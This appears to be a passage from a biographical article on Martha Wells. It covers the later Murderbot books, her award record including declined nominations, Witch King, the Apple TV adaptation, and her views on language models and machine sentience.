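Wells had never planned a series. She assumed that each book she sold would be the only one, or at best the first of two, because she had never been popular enough to count on more. When Tordotcom asked for a second novella, she could have written something unrelated, but she wanted to continue with Murderbot. She intended Murderbot to return to Mensah in *Artificial Condition* and have to rescue her. The book came nowhere near that point, so she asked Tordotcom whether it wanted two more novellas.

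All three sequels came out between May and October 2018. In *Rogue Protocol*, Murderbot collects evidence against GrayCris, the company that tried to kill Mensah's team, and meets Miki, a trusting robot whose humans treat it as a friend. In *Exit Strategy*, GrayCris has kidnapped Mensah, and Murderbot returns for her even though it is now free to go anywhere.

*Network Effect* (2020), the first full-length novel in the series, took Wells 18 months. She normally finishes a book of that size in less than a year, but this time she kept writing 5,000 to 15,000 words and cutting them. In it, raiders capture Murderbot along with Mensah's daughter, and Murderbot has to help ART find its missing crew. *Fugitive Telemetry* (April 2021) is a murder mystery set before *Network Effect*. *System Collapse* (November 2023) follows directly from *Network Effect*. In it, a corporation is trying to take over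 a colony, and Murderbot is having something like panic attacks. Wells starts these books without a plan, as usual, and looks for a change in Murderbot, which may be as small as deciding to stop ignoring a problem. She thinks the plot should serve that change.

*Tordotcom Publishing Acquires Six Martha Wells Books* (2021) announced the publisher's next deal with her on 26 April, the day before *Fugitive Telemetry* came out. The editor, Lee Harris, had bought three more Murderbot books and three unrelated novels, beginning with the fantasy *Witch King*. Locus' *People & Publishing Roundup, June 2021* (2021) reported that it was the imprint's biggest deal so far.

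### Why the books succeeded

When Liptak asked Wells why readers had responded so strongly, she put luck first, saying she had the right story, title and publisher. Tordotcom was in about the second year of its novella line and already had a mailing list and a reputation. A novella also suits busy readers, who will try an unfamiliar writer at that length more readily than at 100,000 words. Her other reason was the narrator. Wells believes that a specific character appeals to more people than a generic one, contrary to what publishers often assume. Murderbot is very specific about its problems, and she thinks this is why so many people recognise their own in it.

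The awards record supports what she says about the imprint. Hugo voters were clearly reading Tordotcom's novellas before Wells wrote one. On Harris's list of the books he has edited, *All Systems Red* is the third Hugo-winning novella in a row, after Nnedi Okorafor's *Binti* and Seanan McGuire's *Every Heart a Doorway*.

The effect of the publisher's mailing list is harder to judge. Its e-book club gave away the first four novellas in the spring of 2020, ahead of *Network Effect*. Wendell discovered the series that year and thought she had read it about six times by the time she interviewed Wells. The giveaway must have widened the readership, but *All Systems Red* had won its three main prizes two years earlier. The short format likewise does more to explain why people tried the first book than why they kept reading, since *Network Effect* is several times as long and won the same three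 prizes.

Reviewers mostly agree with Wells about the narrator. In MPR News' *Sulky, cynical 'Murderbot' is one of sci-fi's most human characters* (2019), the critic called the story of *All Systems Red* "simple to the point of nonexistence" but thought Wells had hidden something delicate and nuanced inside it. Publishers Weekly also found the action plot basically familiar but thought the character gave it depth. *Liz Bourke and Adrienne Martini Review Fugitive Telemetry by Martha Wells* (2021) opened by remarking that everyone knew about Murderbot. The reviewer found *Fugitive Telemetry* less substantial than *Network Effect*, which the reviewer had read four times within a month of getting it.

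Readers have also recognised themselves in Murderbot for different reasons. In *Life Lessons From a Murderbot* (2023), a trans woman describes crying at the end of *All Systems Red* without at first knowing why. The autistic essayist knew that many autistic people object to any robot that resembles them, because robots supposedly have no feelings, but considered Murderbot an excellent exception. Petra Mayer of NPR Books thought the series spoke to everyone who had ever had to hide who they were. One of Wendell's readers described *Network Effect* as romantic suspense for people who do not feel romantic attraction, and Wells agreed that this was pretty much right. Both essays appeared on the publisher's website, which was unlikely to publish unfavourable responses, but the variety is still what Wells's theory would predict.

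A specific, vulnerable hero cannot fully explain Murderbot's success, because Wells had written one before. Moon, in the Raksura books, is also an anxious outsider who hides what he is from the people he protects, and those novels sold far fewer copies. The Murderbot series had the advantages of a short first book and a publisher whose novellas already had readers. Murderbot also tells its own story, with jokes, while Wells wrote about Moon in the third person. She was probably right to credit both luck and the narrator.

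Wells's agent, Jennifer Jackson (2021), reported that *Fugitive Telemetry* entered the *New York Times* combined print and e-book list at number 4 and the *USA Today* list at number 7. In early 2023, when six books were out, the publisher announced on Reactor that the series had sold more than a million copies.

### Awards accepted and declined

The table gives the year of each award rather than the year of publication. The wins and nominations come from the Science Fiction Awards Database's *Martha Wells Chronology*. The Ignotus is a Spanish award and the Seiun is a Japanese one. Members of the Dragon Con convention vote on the Dragon Award, and the British Science Fiction Association gives the BSFA Award.

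| Work | Won | Finalist or placed | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| *All Systems Red* (2017) | Hugo, Nebula, Locus 2018; Ignotus 2020 | Philip K. Dick 2018; Prometheus 2019 | |
| *Artificial Condition* (2018) | Hugo, Locus 2019 | Nebula 2019 | |
| *Rogue Protocol* (2018) | | Locus 2019 (third) | Hugo 2019 |
| *Exit Strategy* (2018) | | BSFA 2019 | Hugo 2019 |
| *Network Effect* (2020) | Hugo, Nebula, Locus 2021 | Dragon 2020; Seiun 2022 | |
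| The series | Hugo (Best Series) 2021 | Seiun 2020 | |
| *Fugitive Telemetry* (2021) | Locus 2022 | | Hugo, Nebula 2022 |
| *System Collapse* (2023) | Locus 2024; Seiun 2025 | Dragon 2024 | Hugo, Nebula 2024 |

All of Wells's Hugo and Nebula wins are for Murderbot. Liptak reports that she declined nominations for *Rogue Protocol* and *Exit Strategy*, which matches the official Hugo statistics for 2019. All three of her 2018 novellas had enough votes for the final ballot and would have filled half of its six places. She accepted only the nomination for *Artificial Condition*, which won.

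In 2022 Wells turned down a Nebula nomination for *Fugitive Telemetry*. She wrote on her blog that after so many nominations and wins for the series, "someone else could use this nomination better than I could" (Hershberger, 2022, *Martha Wells Declines Nebula Nomination*). The Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association added that she wanted to make room for other people's work. Because of a tie for sixth place, her withdrawal put two more novellas on the ballot. She also declined that year's Hugo nomination for the same book, according to Harris, who had edited three of the six novellas on the Hugo ballot.

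She also declined nominations for *System Collapse* in 2024. The association's announcement, which a user copied into MetaFilter's *Finalists for the 59th Nebula Awards*, recalled her reason from 2022 without giving a new one. Nicholas Whyte, who administered the Hugos that year, wrote in From the Heart of Europe's *Hugo question, answered* that she had made no statement beforehand. When he wrote to tell her that two of her novels had qualified, she declined for one and accepted for the other.

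Wells declined the Hugo nomination for *System Collapse* and kept her fantasy novel *Witch King* on the ballot, although *System Collapse* had more support. According to Glasgow 2024's *2024 Hugo Voting Statistics* (2024), 135 people had nominated it, compared with 100 for *Witch King*. The next book in line was ineligible, so the free place went to Vajra Chandrasekera's first novel, *The Saint of Bright Doors*, which finished fifth, one place behind *Witch King*.

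## Witch King, television and statements on AI, 2020 to 2026

When Wells was getting ready to publish *Network Effect* in 2020, people asked whether she could write a novel, though she had already published 17. She told Reactor that many Murderbot readers had no idea she had written fantasy, or any novels at all. Her next novel, *Witch King*, was a fantasy.

### *Witch King* and its sequel

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Wells could not write for about six months. She then wrote *Witch King*, which Tordotcom published in May 2023, six years after her last fantasy novel.

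Its hero, Kai, is an immortal demon from the underearth who lives in borrowed bodies. By an old agreement with the Saredi, a people of the grasslands, a demon may enter the body of someone who has just died and live on as a member of that person's family. Kai's first body belonged to a young woman named Enna. His magic draws on pain, and he prefers to use his own. When the novel opens, somebody has murdered him and shut his mind in a trap made of water. He wakes when a minor mage tries to harness his power, and he defeats the mage. He and his friend Ziede, a witch, then set out to find her missing wife, Tahren, and to learn who betrayed them.

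Other chapters go back decades, to a war against the Hierarchs, conquerors who slaughtered whole peoples, including most of the Saredi. The Hierarchs held Kai prisoner until a captive prince, Bashasa, began a revolt. In the later story, Bashasa is dead, the victors govern through a coalition called the Rising World, and Kai has reason to think someone wants to turn it into an empire.

Wells told Reactor that she could not have sold *Witch King* earlier, and could not have written it either, because she lacked the experience. The success of Murderbot let her try riskier things. One risk was leaving the reader to work out the book's history from two alternating stories. Kai lived through that history and has no reason to explain it to anyone, whereas Moon, in the Raksura books, needs everything explained to him.

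*Witch King* won the Dragon Award for fantasy in 2023. In 2024 it won the Locus Award for best fantasy novel, and Wells's *System Collapse* won the one for science fiction. *Witch King* was also a finalist for the Hugo, the Nebula and the World Fantasy Award. Some of that support must have come from people who first read Wells for Murderbot, though judging by the Hugo nominating figures, not all of them seem to have followed her into fantasy.

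*Queen Demon* came out in October 2025. Tahren's brother, Dahin, believes he has clues to the Hierarchs' Well, the source of their power. Kai and his friends join his search for it, knowing that he is hiding something. The story again moves between two periods. Reading Reality's *A- #BookReview* found the series fascinating because its heroes cannot rebuild until they have dealt with the messes left behind. A fan who blogs as owlmoose heard Wells read from the book in August 2025 at the World Science Fiction Convention in Seattle, where Wells was a guest of honour.

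In spring 2026 Wells was nearing the middle of a third book, *Hierarch*, the point at which her novels usually get easier. She told Wendell in *721. Exploring Platform Decay with Martha Wells* that later volumes are harder in one respect, because she has to remember what she called a place and who knows about what, while in a first book she makes things up "willy-nilly".

### The early novels return

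Tordotcom also reissued Wells's first four novels, which no publisher had wanted to reprint in the late 2000s. *City of Bones* came out in 2023, a few months after *Witch King*, and *The Element of Fire*, *The Death of the Necromancer* and *Wheel of the Infinite* followed in 2024. Gizmodo's *Martha Wells on Her Return to Fantasy* announced the two Ile-Rien reissues alongside the interview about *Witch King*.

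Locus describes the reissues as the author's preferred editions, meaning that Wells revised the texts. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction records a revised version of *The Element of Fire* from 2006, so this was the novel's second revision.

### *Murderbot* on television

An earlier option on *All Systems Red* was for a film, which was never made. Paul and Chris Weitz, the brothers who directed *About a Boy*, then optioned the story through their production company, Depth of Field. Apple's streaming service released their ten-part series, *Murderbot*, between May and July 2025. Alexander Skarsgård played the SecUnit, and Wells was a consulting producer.

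Wells could spend only one day on the set of the first season. She watched Roseanne Liang, who was directing, block out a scene, run it, and keep adjusting it with the actors and the Weitzes. To Wells it was like watching people edit a book in three dimensions. She also remembered a man painting the pieces of a model gun that blows up in one scene, so that they would look right lying on the ground. She told Wendell that she had known in principle how many people a series needs, but could not take it for granted after seeing them work.

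Wells very much liked some of the television adaptation's inventions. In Kenna Hughes-Castleberry's *Martha Wells' next 'Murderbot Diaries' book is 'the family roadtrip from hell on Ringworld'* (2026), an interview for Space.com, she singled out the embroidery on the Preservation team's clothes. The costume designers had decided that Arada, one of the scientists, would get bored on the journey through the wormhole and take up sewing. Wells now sometimes hears the actors' voices when she writes dialogue.

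Scientific American reported in 2025 that the series was consistently among Apple's most-watched programmes and that Apple had renewed it. A year later, Gizmodo's *The Winners of the 61st Nebula Awards Are Here* reported that the series had won the Ray Bradbury Nebula Award for dramatic presentation, but still called the show underappreciated.

Readers of the books were more divided. Under Wells's 2026 interview with Reactor, one complained that the show had turned the scientists into caricatures of hippies, dropped a character named Overse, invented another called Leebeebee, and added a riot to the last episode for more action. Others regretted that every adaptation so far, including the audiobooks, had given a genderless narrator a man's voice. A commenter who accused the show of whitewashing Murderbot took Wells's praise as proof that she approved. Another replied that authors rarely criticise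 a production while it is still running, because doing so could hurt their colleagues and their own income. That caution applies to everything Wells has said about the show, though her enthusiasm for the embroidery is hard to doubt.

The second season has been in production since August 2026. It combines *Artificial Condition*, *Rogue Protocol* and *Exit Strategy* because, Wells said, the writers would have had to add a lot to make a full season from any one of them. Readers who disliked the additions to the first season may prefer this approach. The new season will also include more of *The Rise and Fall of Sanctuary Moon*, Murderbot's favourite serial, which the show presents as an outrageous soap opera. Fans have compared the serial to *Doctor Who* and *Star Trek*, but Wells thinks it is closer to *Days of Our Lives*.

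### Four Hugos or five

On 30 August 2026 the series episode "All Systems Red" won the Hugo for Best Dramatic Presentation, Short Form. The Hugo Awards' *2026 Hugo Awards Results* (2026) lists the episode as written by Paul and Chris Weitz, directed by Liang and based on Wells's book. Wells has won four Hugos for her own writing, for *All Systems Red*, *Artificial Condition*, *Network Effect* and the series as a whole. Some counts now include the episode's award and give her five.

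The fifth probably comes from publicity. *2026 Hugo Award Winners* (2026), an announcement by her agents, the Donald Maass Literary Agency, congratulates the agency's authors on "their" awards and lists the episode among them. It also wrongly lists the winner of Best Short Story under Best Urban Fantasy, a category the Hugos do not have.

According to The Hugo Awards' *2026 Hugo Awards* (2026), Wells's own story "Rapport: Friendship, Solidarity, Communion, Empathy", about ART and its crew, was also a finalist that year, for Best Novelette, but lost to H. H. Pak's "Never Eaten Vegetables". The Ignyte Awards, which honour diversity in speculative fiction, gave Wells their 2026 Ember Award for unsung contributions to the field.

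### *Platform Decay* (2026)

The eighth Murderbot book came out on 5 May 2026. Murderbot has to rescue members of Dr Mensah's family from a corporate station that forms a complete ring around a planet. The ring's sections have separate governments and are hard to travel between. Wells lives in a part of Texas where you need a car for nearly everything, and she put her anger about airports and the lack of trains into the book. She tried openings that explained more before deciding to start in the middle of the mission.

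Murderbot has come for specific people and must decide how much to risk their safety to help others in the same danger. Wells told Hughes-Castleberry that this dilemma was becoming more personal for everyone, and mentioned recent events in Minnesota. Some readers had wondered why Murderbot never starts a SecUnit revolution. Wells thinks it is too anxious for that and would prefer an easy job. She gives that role to Three, another freed SecUnit, which she first imagined as a sidekick. Three abandons the plan, wanders around the ring and begins freeing other SecUnits.

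Wells has one more book to write under her contract and would like to set it on or near Preservation. After that she will take a break from Murderbot and may end the series.

### Wells on language models

Because Wells writes about a sentient machine, interviewers also ask her about real AI. An early example is *Artificial Intelligence in Fiction, Fact, and Our Dreams for the Future* (2020), a discussion among science fiction writers that predates ChatGPT by more than two years. Wells asked the others whether anyone had a way to counter the bias an AI might pick up from trolls and bots on social media. The novelist Malka Older answered that nobody had solved this problem for humans yet.

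By 2025 her tone was much sharper. She told Scientific American that ChatGPT, unlike Murderbot, is not a machine intelligence. She said a large language model matches patterns in words, and companies call it artificial intelligence "as a marketing tool". She thought a real machine intelligence was probably many years away.

The point about the name is historically wrong. John McCarthy and his colleagues used "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a summer research project, and computer scientists have since applied it to programs far simpler than ChatGPT. Companies certainly profit from the term's associations. But part of the disagreement is about definition, since Wells reserves "intelligence" for a sentient individual, while most researchers use it to mean the ability to do certain things. The science fiction writer Ken Liu, by contrast, argues in ChinaTalk's *Ken Liu on AI and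 Freedom* that language models are intelligent but cannot be wise.

There is better evidence for her claim that people readily treat objects as persons, particularly objects that respond to them. In the 1960s people confided in ELIZA, a program that mostly turned their own sentences into questions, though no company was trying to make money from it. Wells says corporations now exploit this habit to make money and take people's jobs. She also suspects that decades of likeable fictional machines helped persuade the public that real AI had arrived. In *The Future of Storytelling in the Age of AI*, from Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, the novelist Nnedi Okorafor answered "Absolutely" when asked whether speculative fiction had influenced the rise of generative AI, but neither writer offers a way to measure the effect.

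Wells has underestimated what language models can do. In 2026, when Wendell remarked that the people who made *Murderbot* might lose their jobs to AI, she replied that the models "mostly can't really do what they're purported to be doing". METR, which tests AI systems, has found rapid growth in the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. If anything, this makes her worry about jobs more serious. When she called talking to the models "a waste of your time", she was speaking specifically of people who think their conversations help a model to become sentient or to learn.

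A program could do all of that work and feel nothing, so METR's results do not settle whether Wells is right about sentience. Andrzej Porębski and Jakub Figura agree with her in *There is no such thing as conscious artificial intelligence* (2025). They argue that fluent language creates an illusion of consciousness, and like Wells they partly blame science fiction. The philosopher Tom McClelland, in *Agnosticism about artificial consciousness* (2025), thinks that believers and sceptics both claim more than the evidence allows, because what scientists know about consciousness comes from living creatures and he sees no sound way to extend it to computers. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, disagrees with Wells on the related question of whether a machine can want anything. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) reports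 that he thinks it can, and its writer suggests that a machine with desires is what people really fear.

In a speech quoted in Freethought Blogs' *You've all read the Murderbot series, I presume?* (2024), Wells said it had been strange to see people take *All Systems Red* for a cute robot story, when she thought she was writing about "slavery and personhood and bodily autonomy". She cited Ann Leckie's view that the usual AI takeover story is a slave revolt with the slaves as the villains. Wells has also called the Murderbot series a slave narrative, and the companies in it own sentient beings as equipment because it is profitable.

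This argument concerns what people would owe to a sentient machine, so it does not depend on whether ChatGPT is sentient. But it makes a mistake about sentience more serious. The owners of SecUnits have a strong incentive to ignore signs that their property is a person, and Wells said in the same speech that humans have always been good at ignoring what they do not want to notice. If McClelland is right, a company could build such a being without being able to tell, and on that point Wells sounds more certain than the evidence allows.
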